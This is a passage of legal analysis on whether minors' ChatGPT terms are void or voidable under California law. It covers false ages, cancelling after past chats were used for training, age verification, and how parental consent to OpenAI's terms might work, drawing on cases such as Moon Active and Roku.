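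OpenAI could argue that a girl who claims to be 30 shouldn't benefit from deceiving it. The plaintiffs answer that section 6701 is a strict liability rule, so the age she typed doesn't matter. The wording supports them because it prohibits a "minor" from making certain contracts, with no exception for a company that believed she was an adult.

A child who gives a false age also keeps the right to cancel, since section 6710 has no exception for a false age. In *Moon Active*, the sign-up screen asked the girl to confirm that she was over 18. Judge Rogers still described her contract as one that a minor could cancel, but left the arbitrator to decide whether the girl had canceled it. A false age could weaken a claim that, like the *Roblox* ruling, relies on what the company knew. It could also make a judge less willing to award the child money.

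**Cancelling now wouldn't undo past training.** In his 2014 blog post, Eric Goldman reads Judge Seeborg's decision to mean that minors can cancel only by closing their accounts, and only for the future. He also cites an earlier case, *A.V. v. iParadigms*, in which students couldn't withdraw a copyright licence they had already granted. On that reading, MC2 could stop OpenAI from using his future chats but would have no claim over chats it had already used.

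### What would change with better age checks

If the plaintiffs are right, perfect age prediction would not solve OpenAI's main legal problem, the lack of parental consent. Knowing which users are 16 might even make that lack harder to excuse.

Goldman warned in 2012, in comments on Balasubramani's post, that websites might have to choose between endless class actions on behalf of children and meaningful age verification. Under the *Doe* theory, even verifying ages wouldn't be enough for a service that admits teenagers. OpenAI would have to either admit only adults or involve a parent.

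How a parent agrees would also matter. If section 6701 does make the terms void, a mother's text message saying "yes, he can use it" might not make the contract valid, because her son would still be the one entering into it. It would be safer for the mother to accept the terms herself on his behalf. The *Roku* and *Garcia* rulings suggest that some judges would then hold the child to them.

That would give the mother a real choice. But if she accepted the terms, her son might have to take future claims to arbitration instead of court, unless she used the 30-day opt-out. None of the parents in *Roku* used their opt-out.

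Some parents may already have partly consented. A mother who has linked her account to her son's has accepted OpenAI's terms for herself, and OpenAI could argue that her agreement covers him too. But the children in *Roku* watched through their parents' accounts, while a teenager on ChatGPT has his own account.
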